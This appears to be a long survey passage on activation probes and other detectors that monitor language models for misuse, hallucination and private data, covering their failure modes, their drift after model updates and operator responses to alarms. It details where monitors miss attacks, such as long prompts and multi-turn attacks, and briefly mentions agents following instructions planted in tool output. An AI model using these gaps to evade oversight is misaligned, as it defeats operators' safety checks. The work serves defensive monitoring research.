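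The group's selected design combines the two approaches. It averages scores within a window of ten consecutive tokens, slides the window along the prompt, and takes the highest of these averages. In the example, one window covers the whole harmful request and averages +5, however long the prompt is. As with the averaging in Anthropic's probe, a single stray token is less likely to raise a flag. (The real probe also uses attention weights inside each window, so a stray token can still dominate if the probe gives it a high weight.)

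| Scoring rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest token, 20 scoring rules | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The figures for long prompts come from modest samples. After the group removed prompts that overlapped with the training data, 436 long attacks remained, so a 3.0% miss rate means at most 13 missed attacks. The 1.2% false positive rate corresponds to 10 of 812 harmless prompts.

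Kramár and colleagues could easily have chosen the wrong design if they had tested without long prompts. The standard attention probe was among the best they tried on public data sets whose training and test examples came from the same source.

### Training on long conversations

Another remedy is to include long prompts in the training data. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, but cost 22 times as much to train. Most of the difficulty comes from storing and moving activations. If each token's vector had 5,000 numbers of two bytes each, a million-token prompt would fill 10 gigabytes at a single layer. The full training set did not fit in the memory of the group's processors, so the software had to move data in and out throughout training.

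That drawback is hard to accept when developers need to train many probes. In the same project, an automated search tried about 2,500 probe designs. The best one it found also did well on long prompts after training on short ones.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI, the company behind the Beam language model, trained on long conversations. Half were longer than 18,600 tokens, and the longest had about 221,000. The probe keeps a memory of 128 numbers and updates it at every token, so each score can depend on earlier messages. With a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the longest of which had about a million tokens.

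Detection still got worse as the preceding text got longer, both for this probe and for the language-model classifiers in the same test. Longer conversations also differ in content, so length may not be the only cause, and only 29 test conversations reached 128,000 tokens.

The labels also matter on long inputs. Alfano and colleagues trained the same detector design once with a label for each passage and once with a single label for each conversation. They measured performance with a version of AUROC limited to false positive rates below 10%. The detector trained on passage labels scored 0.90 at picking out harmful requests, while the one trained on conversation labels scored 0.64. The conversation-label detector did slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, scoring 0.958 against 0.947. An operator that reviews whole conversations afterwards may not need passage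 labels, but one that wants to interrupt the harmful part and let the rest continue probably does.

### What the Gemini thresholds trade away

To set their thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted each type of error by how bad they considered it: 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a past data breach. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. False alarms on ordinary traffic have the highest weight because attacks are a tiny share of that traffic.

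The choice of weights affects both error rates. With an earlier weight of 1 on missed attacks, the selected design flagged 0.2% of short ordinary prompts but missed 17% of short attacks and 10% of long ones. With the weight raised to 5, it flagged 0.7% of the ordinary prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks and 3.0% of long ones. Even 0.7% would be a high false-positive rate for a probe that blocked users without a second check.

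The selected probe also missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns. These conversations start with harmless or ambiguous questions and become clearly malicious only later. The training set contained 41 of them, which probably explains some of the misses. They are also hard to judge from the text, since Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 21%. Another probe missed only 3%, but it flagged 70% of the harmless conversations written to resemble such attacks.

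The group reduced the overall error by sending uncertain cases to a language model. A prompt that scores below a lower threshold passes, one that scores above an upper threshold is flagged, and the language model decides the cases in between. In the Anthropic system of Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, even prompts with very high probe scores go through a second check.

Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though an appendix gives a figure closer to 3% for the same setting. One version of the combination outperformed Flash alone with roughly a fiftieth of the compute.

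The error bars on these results are wide, and those of most combined systems overlap. Much of the uncertainty comes from training, because each probe starts from random values. The group therefore trained every design 100 times and kept the run that did best on separate validation data. When they simulated repeating this process, the selected design beat the one from the automated search only 51% of the time, but it beat the simple averaging probe every time. This is strong evidence against plain averaging, but it doesn't settle which of the better replacements to use.

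Operators have deployed probes despite such uncertainty. In 2026, OpenAI added activation classifiers for sensitive subjects to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that the cyber safeguards can hinder harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

### Signal words in synthetic examples

Operators often lack real examples to train a probe on, because the failure is rare or the messages are private. They can have a language model write examples instead, but the probe may then learn that model's writing habits along with the intended concept.

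McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues ran into this problem in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). Their probe reads the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to flag high-stakes conversations, where a model's output could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. It doesn't judge whether the user is malicious or the model's answer is wrong.

GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples. When the researchers asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, particular words made the two kinds too easy to tell apart. So they had GPT-4o invent situations first, then write messages about each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They also trained a classifier that uses only word counts, and removed any example it classified very confidently, because a word such as "trivial" had probably revealed the label.

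The filtering did not remove every shortcut. The finished probe flagged a harmless message from someone who had gone through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". A phrase like "minor wound" also sometimes lowered the score when the situation was serious. The researchers wrote the test messages by hand to find weaknesses, so these cases do not show how common such errors would be in live traffic.

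*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) compared a probe with a classifier that used only the wording, apparently on the medical records in the same test data. The AUROC was 0.945 for the probe and 0.940 for the classifier. At thresholds chosen to keep false alarms below 5%, the probe caught 50% of the high-stakes cases and the classifier caught 38%, while each flagged 1% or less of the low-stakes cases. The activations therefore added useful information beyond the wording, even though the AUROC barely changed.

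McKenzie and colleagues' best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 across six outside data sets, most of them written by people. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. Half of the test messages were high-stakes. If only 1% of live messages were, about 30% of the messages the same probe flagged would be high-stakes.

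Live traffic would also be harder for a deployed probe to score because it would include ambiguous messages. GPT-4o labelled the test data, and the researchers discarded messages that it rated as ambiguous.

For this probe, averaging over the whole conversation worked better than taking a maximum, even over 40-token windows. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes usually depend on context from the whole conversation. A harmful request hidden in code, by contrast, occupies a few tokens and has little to do with the rest of the prompt. A scoring rule that works for one target can therefore fail for another, and an operator has to test it on inputs of realistic length.

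### Rakuten's filter for private data

The Japanese company Rakuten could not train a detector on its customers' private messages, although the detector had to work on those messages. Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before further processing, and it cared most about not missing any. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the filter that Rakuten deployed in 2025. Goodfire built the filter, so this is a vendor's account of its own product, although some of the authors work at Rakuten.

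The filter reads the activations of a sidecar model, Llama 3.1 8B, which processes each message in parallel with the main model. Rakuten can therefore replace its main model without retraining the filter.

Goodfire first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that turns each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position in the list is a feature, and a feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept. One feature might respond to street names, for example. The calculation is

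z = TopK(W·h)

where h is the activation, W holds one row of learned weights for each feature, and TopK keeps the largest results and sets the rest to zero. Suppose h = (2, −1) and three features have the weights (1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The results are 3, 2 and −1, and keeping only the largest gives z = (3, 0, 0). Goodfire's autoencoder has 32,768 features, eight times as many as there are numbers in the activation. It learned them from general English and Japanese text, without any labels for private data.

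A small classifier then uses the features for each token to label it as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. Language models wrote all the labelled messages Goodfire used to train the classifier.

Goodfire could not see Rakuten's real messages when it prepared the training data. The real messages varied more in format and length than the training data and contained a different mix of private items. In a test on real Japanese and English messages, the sparse-autoencoder probes had better recall than probes on raw activations, whose performance dropped much more from synthetic to real data.

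This surprised Goodfire, because most earlier studies had found no advantage for autoencoder probes. Tillman and Mossing had found one when little computing power was available for detection. Language may be part of the explanation. On synthetic data, the autoencoder probes did better in Japanese and in mixed Japanese and English, but not in English alone. These tests allow only a rough comparison, because they used different autoencoders and the Japanese test used a different version of Llama.

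In a separate comparison of methods, the filter had an F1 score of 96%. The same Llama model scored 51% when Goodfire prompted it to find the private data itself. The model had evidently computed much of the necessary information but could not use it well in a written answer. Larger models could do the task when prompted, but cost 10 to 500 times as much as the filter.

An F1 of 96% doesn't show how many private items the filter missed, which was Rakuten's main concern. Recall could be as low as 92% with that score if every flag were correct.

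The probe's closest competitor was DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task. DeBERTa did as well as the probe on exact matches, where the detector marks precisely the right tokens, and better on partial matches, where it marks at least half of them. If a detector marks five of the eight tokens in an address, that counts as a partial match, but the other three get through.

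Accuracy was therefore not a reason to prefer the probe. Goodfire argues instead that once a sidecar is running, an operator can add probes for other kinds of content at almost no extra running cost and without affecting the existing ones. To cover new content with a fine-tuned model, the operator would have to retrain it or run a second one. This argument is good for a company with many rules to enforce but weak for one that needs a single filter.

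Goodfire avoided long inputs by splitting text into sections of at most 128 tokens. In its tests, neighbouring sections overlapped by 32 tokens, so a short item cut off at the end of one section would usually appear whole in the next. Short sections also help because activation vectors tend to get larger as the context grows, which can make a probe less accurate. Splitting text this way works for private data because a few nearby words are usually enough to recognise a phone number or an address. It would work badly for a request that is harmful only because of something the user said much earlier.

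Goodfire's account gives no figures from after the launch on how many private items the filter has missed or how often it has removed harmless text. The test on real messages is still better evidence than most offline results for such detectors, because the messages came from the service where the filter would run.

### Real examples and new thresholds

A few labelled examples from the live service can make up for much of what synthetic data lacks. McKenzie and colleagues found that 32 of them raised the high-stakes probe's mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256, it rose above 0.97, and the probe beat every language-model classifier tested, including a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. This comparison favours the probe somewhat, because the researchers did not give the fine-tuned classifiers the same extra examples. The synthetic data still helped, since a probe trained on both kinds beat one trained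 only on the 256 real examples.

Real examples do not remove the gap entirely. More than half of the conversations used to train Reflection AI's probe came from deployment, but the probe still did worse on deployment data than on synthetic conversations. Alfano and colleagues report these results at two thresholds, meant to flag at most 1% and 5% of harmless conversations:

| Source of test conversations | Harmful ones caught, 1% setting | Harmless ones flagged, 1% setting | Harmful ones caught, 5% setting | Harmless ones flagged, 5% setting |
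|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 92.1% | 0.2% | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment | 72.7% | 1.3% | 92.5% | 6.9% |

On deployment data, the probe missed more harmful conversations and flagged more harmless ones. Moving the threshold could reduce one of these errors only by increasing the other. A developer who tested the probe only on synthetic conversations would have overestimated its recall by about 19 percentage points at the stricter setting.

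A change in tasks alone can push a detector's false alarm rate above its intended limit. Gao tested whether detectors could predict if an AI agent would carry out a planted instruction it had just read in a tool's output. The agent attempted each task ten times, and Gao counted a task as a false alarm if the detector flagged any attempt in which the agent behaved safely. Gao used 100 tasks to set a threshold for a false alarm rate of at most 10%. On 75 new tasks, a probe that used activations had a rate of 18.7%. If the two sets of tasks had been alike, there would have been only a 0.2% chance of a result that high. A detector that used text instead did no better, at 20.0%, so the change in tasks was probably the cause.

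Operators can reset the threshold using harmless examples from the live service, but they need enough of them. Gao calculates that 95% confidence in a 5% false-alarm limit requires at least 59 independent harmless cases, and a 10% limit at least 29. Another agent benchmark had only 23, so Gao set no threshold for it. Several attempts at the same task count as one case, because their scores are likely to be similar. Collecting more cases from an old benchmark would not help if live users ask for different things.

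## When the monitored model is updated

A detector can stop working when the model it monitors changes, even if users keep sending the same kinds of messages. A probe's weights correspond to directions in one model's activations. A confidence threshold depends on a given probability, such as 0.6, still indicating the same degree of doubt. A detector that labels tokens depends on the tokenizer splitting text into tokens much as it did before the update.

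Operators often change their models by training them further, compressing them to run on less hardware, or replacing them with a new release. After an update, the detector may keep producing scores without an error message, even though the scores no longer mean what they did before.

### How a rotation breaks a probe

Suppose activations have two entries, and a probe computes a raw score by subtracting 2 from the first entry. It flags anything above 0. In the original model, a fabricated date has the activation (3, 3) and a correct date has (1, 3), so their scores are +1 and −1. The operator then retrains the model, and this happens to turn the whole activation space clockwise:

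| Model | Fabricated date | Correct date | Old probe's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 3) | (1, 3) | +1 and −1 |
| After a 30° turn | (4.10, 1.10) | (2.37, 2.10) | +2.10 and +0.37 |
| After a 90° turn | (3, −3) | (3, −1) | +1 and +1 |

After the 30° turn, the probe still ranks the fabricated date higher, so its AUROC is unchanged, but it flags both dates. Raising the threshold to 1.2 would fix this. After the 90° turn, both dates get the same score, so no threshold can separate them. A new probe could still separate them perfectly, because the second entry is −3 for the fabricated date and −1 for the correct one.

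The gap between the two scores shrinks with the cosine of the angle, from 2 to 1.73 to 0. Real activations have thousands of entries, and part of a rotation may be in directions that do not affect the probe's score.

### Old probes on updated models

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open-weight models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes conversations, private data and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then applied the probes unchanged to updated versions of the models, and counted any fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

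| Update | Median change in AUROC | Tests with a large drop | Tests with AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning a compressed model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Compression here means quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. Unlike fine-tuning, it is designed to leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

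How much an update degraded a probe depended heavily on what the probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of tests of private-data probes showed a large drop, compared with 8% for refusal probes. AUROC understated some of the losses. For the high-stakes probes, median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 12 percentage points.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much smaller losses after heavier retraining. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four pre-trained models and moved them to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A 30° rotation alone should have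 left 87% of the separation between the classes. On the reasoning models, where the direction had rotated by 30° to 35°, the probes kept 88% to 98% of it.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of harmful prompts and harmless ones with the same alarming words, and so did Duan for the refusal probes that stayed stable. The kind of harm XSTest covers may be easier to detect after an update than private data.

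The token position a probe reads may matter too. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes that recognise a text's authorship. Probes that read the tokens of the text transferred between pre-trained and post-trained models with little loss. At the last position, where the model starts to form its answer, post-training weakened the signal in four of six model families, even for probes trained and tested on the same version. Duan's probes read the last token of a prompt in chat format, which normally comes after the user's text. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the text, with no chat formatting.

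Even where the ranking was preserved, the old threshold did not work well. At that threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of a second set of alarming but harmless prompts on the original models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. This resembles the 30° turn in the example. An operator who checked only AUROC after the update could have missed the extra false alarms.

Compression deserves some caution despite Duan's reassuring figures. In another of Duan's papers, *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), compressing a model to six bits improved its perplexity, but only 51.3% of its active sparse-autoencoder features survived. A detector that reads such features, as Rakuten's filter does, might therefore be more fragile than an ordinary linear probe. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports very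 accurate probes on four-bit models, but these were trained on the compressed models' own activations. The result shows that a compressed model still carries the signal, but not that a probe trained before compression can still read it.

Compression can also make failures more common. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) tested how often models invent software package names in shell commands. Eight-bit compression raised the rate moderately, and four-bit compression raised it sharply. If the failure rate doubles and a detector's recall stays the same, the detector misses twice as many failures.

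*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports that standard probes did no better than guessing when moved between two unrelated models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even though the models' activation vectors have the same length.

All of these measurements come from open-weight models. Anthropic presumably has to refit its misuse probe for each new Claude model. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not appear to have published results on how well an unchanged probe works on the next release, and Goodfire has not published any for Rakuten's filter.

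### Confidence after further training

Further training tends to damage calibration, so an update can also change what a confidence score means. The best-known early example is GPT-4, whose calibration on multiple-choice questions became much worse during post-training, according to OpenAI's 2023 report. Calibration can worsen even when accuracy improves (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026), so an operator who tracks only accuracy would not notice.

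Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that this training raised the models' confidence and worsened their overconfidence. Their calibration error on mathematics was already above 0.3 before this training. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model that is 90% confident and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.3.

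Suppose a detector flags answers with confidence below 0.70. Before an update, a typical wrong answer has confidence 0.60 and a typical right one 0.85. After the update, the figures are 0.88 and 0.96. The detector now misses the typical wrong answer, although a threshold of 0.92 would catch it.

Some updates improve calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Qwen model on worked examples after reinforcement learning restored well-calibrated confidence. A threshold that suited the overconfident version would then raise too many flags, so operators need to recheck the threshold after any further training.

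### A detector tied to one tokenizer

One tokenizer may treat "1931" as a single token, while another splits it into "19" and "31". A detector trained on one set of token boundaries may do worse on another.

*LettucePrevent* (2026), a system that Leon Beccard built for a master's thesis in Vienna, seems to have this problem. At each step, a small detector compares the model's most likely next tokens with a source document. The software then lowers the probability of any that the detector judges to be unsupported. The detector reads text instead of activations, and it learned from text split by the tokenizer of Llama 3.1. Beccard tested it on 450 prompts:

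| Model | Unsupported passages without it | With it | Change | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2,837 | 2,082 | −26.6% | 742% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,808 | 1,741 | −3.7% | 102% |
| Mistral 7B | 2,232 | 2,269 | +1.7% | 144% |

Only the Llama-2 result was statistically significant. Beccard attributes this to Llama-2's token boundaries matching those in the training data. The test doesn't establish that, because the detector ran at every step on Llama-2 but skipped steps where the other models were confident. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 also have different tokenizers, with vocabularies of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, so the match is partial at best. The result shows that an operator can't assume such a detector will work on a new model.

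### Services that withhold log-probabilities

An update can also remove the signal altogether. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why two Gemini models no longer returned log-probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. According to the reply, models numbered 3.X intentionally no longer return them.

OpenAI's position on log-probabilities is less clear. Reasoning models do not support them, according to an error message one user quotes in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's forum. But other tests in the thread obtained them for the chosen tokens from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, at least with reasoning switched off. Requests for the probabilities of alternative tokens often failed with a server error. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a customer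 who had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini had to remove the feature and asked for another way to score confidence. These threads do not cover either company's latest models.

A customer who loses access to log-probabilities can use semantic entropy, which costs more, or ask the model how confident it is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites earlier work in which stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities of instruction-tuned models.

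### Retraining or realigning the probe

Operators have several ways to keep a detector working:

| Remedy | Cost | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the probe and reset the threshold | Labelled examples and testing at each update | Time before the new model is protected |
| Map new activations onto old ones | Unlabelled prompts, run through both models | Some accuracy, especially between unrelated models |
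| Probe a separate, frozen model | Running that model on every answer | Signals from the monitored model itself |
| Check only the text | Depends on the check | All internal signals |
| Track errors with human labels | A steady supply of labels | Time, because errors must accumulate first |

According to *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026), retraining the probe is usually the best choice if the labelled texts still exist. The operator runs the texts through the new model and fits a new probe, which takes little computation. The old labels remain valid if they describe the user's request, such as whether it is harmful. Labels that describe the model's behaviour may need replacing, because the new model may behave differently. Hallucination falls between these cases. The new model will write different answers, but the operator can still run the old labelled answers through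 it to fit the new probe, an approach that worked for the entity probe.

Refitting the probe as the model changes seems to matter more than how the operator refits it. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models to lower a probe's harm score, and the models' activations drifted away from the original probe. Updating the probe continuously worked about as well as replacing it with a new one at each step.

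An operator without labels can try to undo the rotation. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the result. In the two-dimensional example, the map would turn the activations back by 90°, and the scores would again be +1 and −1. This method repaired all 111 damaged cases in the test. Recovering half of the lost AUROC counted as a repair, which is a lenient standard, but the private-data probes returned almost exactly to their original level. The operator still has to check the threshold.

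Alpman and Altun used a similar map, fitted on 600 sentences, to move probes between unrelated models. For three properties of the prompt, the probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their advantage over guessing. They did worse at predicting whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, where the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Even the successful transfers saved little labelling, because a new probe trained on 4 to 57 labelled examples, depending on the task, could match them.

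Another method runs the same reference examples through every model and describes each activation by its angles to the reference activations. In *Relative Representations*, probes built this way kept at least 85% of their advantage over guessing, on average, when they were moved to another model. But a probe that predicted whether a mathematics solution would be correct scored only 0.52 when moved to GPT-OSS-20B, while one trained on that model scored 0.79. An operator with no labels for the new model would not have known that the transfer had failed.

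### Observer models and text checks

A probe can avoid the problem of model updates by reading the activations of a separate model that never changes. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, call this model an observer. It processes the source documents, the question and the finished answer, but generates no text. The probe averages the observer's middle-layer activations over the answer and estimates whether the answer contains anything the sources do not support. Rakuten's sidecar uses the same principle for private data.

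The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 labelled answers from six models and tested it on 2,700 more from the same six. Its AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89, depending on the observer. To imitate a change of model, they retrained it without one model's answers and tested it on that model. They estimate that leaving a model out of training lowers AUROC on that model by at most about 0.02. All six models date from 2023, so the test provides little evidence about how the probe would perform on text from much newer ones.

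The observer had to process each answer, which took 60 to 198 milliseconds on a data-centre chip. Asking the observer whether the answer was supported worked much worse, with AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.73, although the researchers tried only one prompt.

This probe also performs worse when failures are rare. For the two models that hallucinated in about 10% of their answers, its F1 score at the standard threshold was 40%, compared with 76% overall. An operator who upgrades to a more accurate model would therefore have to reset the threshold, even though the observer had not changed.

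The observer also has to stay exactly the same. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran it at a different numerical precision than in training, the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16, a larger loss than Duan usually found after compression.

Text-based checks do not depend on any model's activations. The text detector in the same comparison had an AUROC of 0.86, and averaging its score with the probe's raised this to 0.92. *LettucePrevent* includes a very simple rule that blocks any number missing from the source document. On all three models tested, the rule cut invented numbers written in digits by 65% to 86% and added only 5% to 9% to the running time. However, it also blocks numbers the model has calculated correctly, such as a percentage change.

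### Monitoring the detector with a few human labels

An operator can also measure a detector's errors in use and raise an alarm when they become too common. Human labels are expensive, while an automatic judge, such as another language model, is cheap but may be biased. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. In its simplest form, their estimate is

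error rate = judge's rate on unlabelled cases + (human rate − judge's rate on labelled cases)

Suppose the judge finds errors in 8% of the unlabelled cases. On a smaller labelled sample, people find errors in 12% and the judge in 9%. The judge's rate on that sample is three percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 8% + 3% = 11%. The full method gives the judge less weight when its verdicts correlate weakly with the human labels.

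The method then subtracts a margin for chance from the estimated error rate to get a lower bound. The margin shrinks as cases accumulate. The method raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds a limit, which is the highest plausible error rate before deployment plus a tolerance. If the limit is 8% and the estimated error rate is 11%, a margin of four points gives a lower bound of 7% and no alarm. If the estimate stays at 11% while the margin shrinks to two points, the lower bound rises to 9% and the alarm goes off.

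This method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however many times the operator checks. An ordinary statistical test would eventually raise one if the operator repeated it every day. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 25% in most of their experiments. The guarantee holds even if the judge is inaccurate, but the labelled cases have to be a random sample of the traffic.

In a test on a language model, each step supplied one human label and 15 unlabelled cases. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 using human labels alone. The judge therefore saved about 30 steps, but the alarm still came more than 200 steps after the error rate crossed the limit.

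The method averages errors over the whole period, so a long run of low error rates can delay detection of a bad update. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 1,000 steps and an update raises it to 15%. If the limit is 7%, the true average doesn't reach it for another 250 steps. Restarting the count at each release avoids this delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 25% per release, the chance of at least one false alarm over four releases could reach 68%.

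Zhang and colleagues monitored models' errors, and nobody appears to have published a test of their method on a failure detector. An operator could count each false flag or missed failure as an error by the detector. This would suit common failures such as hallucination better than rare misuse, because 500 randomly chosen cases with a failure rate of 1% would include only about five failures, too few to measure recall.

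### Rules for updating medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise planned updates to AI in medical devices in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Congress wrote this procedure into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024.

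The same approach could work for detectors. Before each release, an operator would run the old detector on the new model and compare its recall and false positive rate with limits set in advance. If the detector missed those limits, the operator would have to repair it before the release. But the FDA's procedure applies only to medical devices and covers only changes that the manufacturer has described. A manufacturer that builds on another company's language model may not know what the next version will change, or whether it will still return log-probabilities.

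## How operators respond to flags

Even an accurate detector helps little if operators respond badly to its flags. After many false alarms, they may stop taking its flags seriously, which researchers call alarm fatigue. If the detector is usually right, they may stop checking the cases it doesn't flag, which researchers call complacency or over-reliance.

Few published studies examine how people respond to flags from probes. The closest evidence comes from flight and driving simulators, deployed medical AI, and experiments that show people how confident a language model is.

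### Alarm fatigue and over-reliance

Alarm researchers distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (assuming nothing is wrong when it stays silent). *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* attributes the terms to work by Meyer. Both are purely behavioural, so researchers can measure them without knowing how people feel about the machine.

In theory, compliance should depend on the detector's precision. Reliance should depend on its negative predictive value, the share of unflagged cases that really are fine. With base rate π, recall r and false positive rate f,

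negative predictive value = (1 − π)(1 − f) / ((1 − π)(1 − f) + π(1 − r))

A detector with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10% gives these figures:

| Base rate | Flags that are right | Unflagged cases that are fine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 96.4% |
| 1% | 6.6% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 99.97% |

As failures become rarer, operators have more reason to ignore flags and less reason to check unflagged cases. The last column can also make the detector look better than it is. At a base rate of 1%, 99% of cases are already free of errors before the detector is applied, so the absence of a flag only lowers the chance of an error from 1% to 0.34%.

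In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had four groups of people fly simulated drones. The pilots had to complete missions and search the ground while monitoring the aircraft's systems. One group had no automatic monitor, and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had monitors that were 60% reliable, one of which leaned towards false alarms and the other towards missing faults.

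In simulations like this, pilots handled faults worse when the monitor was prone to false alarms, and did worse on their other tasks when it was prone to missing faults. In the second case, they presumably spent more time watching the gauges because they couldn't rely on the monitor to alert them.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found that misses reduced only reliance, but false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance. One likely reason is that people notice every false alarm but overlook many misses.

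In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people ignored warnings that included false alarms, whether the warnings were fairly reliable or not. The same paper cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false alarm rates. In one study, false alarms even helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. A false alarm rate that is tolerable in one job may therefore not be tolerable in another.

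Experiments have also found complacency in people who monitor automated systems. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand. Both experts and novices become complacent.

A person working with a detector can also perform worse than the detector alone. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that most studies find people use alarm systems too little and trust their own judgement too much. People can also follow bad recommendations. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* tested three AI aids on 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, who judged ten past patient cases. With each aid, they did better when the AI was most accurate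 and worse when it was most misleading.

*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes alarm fatigue at Duke University's hospital, where staff had learned to dismiss pop-up warnings about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In 2016 Duke began work on a replacement that used deep learning to send more targeted alerts. Duke also changed who handled the alerts, sending them to the hospital's rapid-response nurses, who then informed the doctors.

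### Safety-net alerts in German breast screening

The most informative field study of how experts respond to AI alerts is PRAIM (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). It covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The alert used an image classifier's confidence score to catch possible mistakes by radiologists, so PRAIM provides evidence on how people respond to flags but not on how well AI systems detect their own errors.

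In German screening, two radiologists read each set of X-rays independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The AI software, made by the Berlin company Vara, gave each exam a score from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it was. Two thresholds sorted the exams:

- **Confidently normal.** The software labelled these exams "normal" in the radiologist's list. They made up 57% of the total.
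- **Uncertain.** The software added no label and gave no advice.
- **Confidently suspicious.** The radiologist first read the exam without help. If the radiologist passed it as unsuspicious, a "safety net" alert appeared and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could then accept or reject the alert.

The AI group contained every exam that at least one radiologist had read with Vara's software. Its alerts led to these outcomes:

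| Stage | Exams | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| In the AI group | 260,739 | |
| Score high enough for an alert | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Alert shown after a radiologist had passed the exam | 2,233 | 56% |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 38% |

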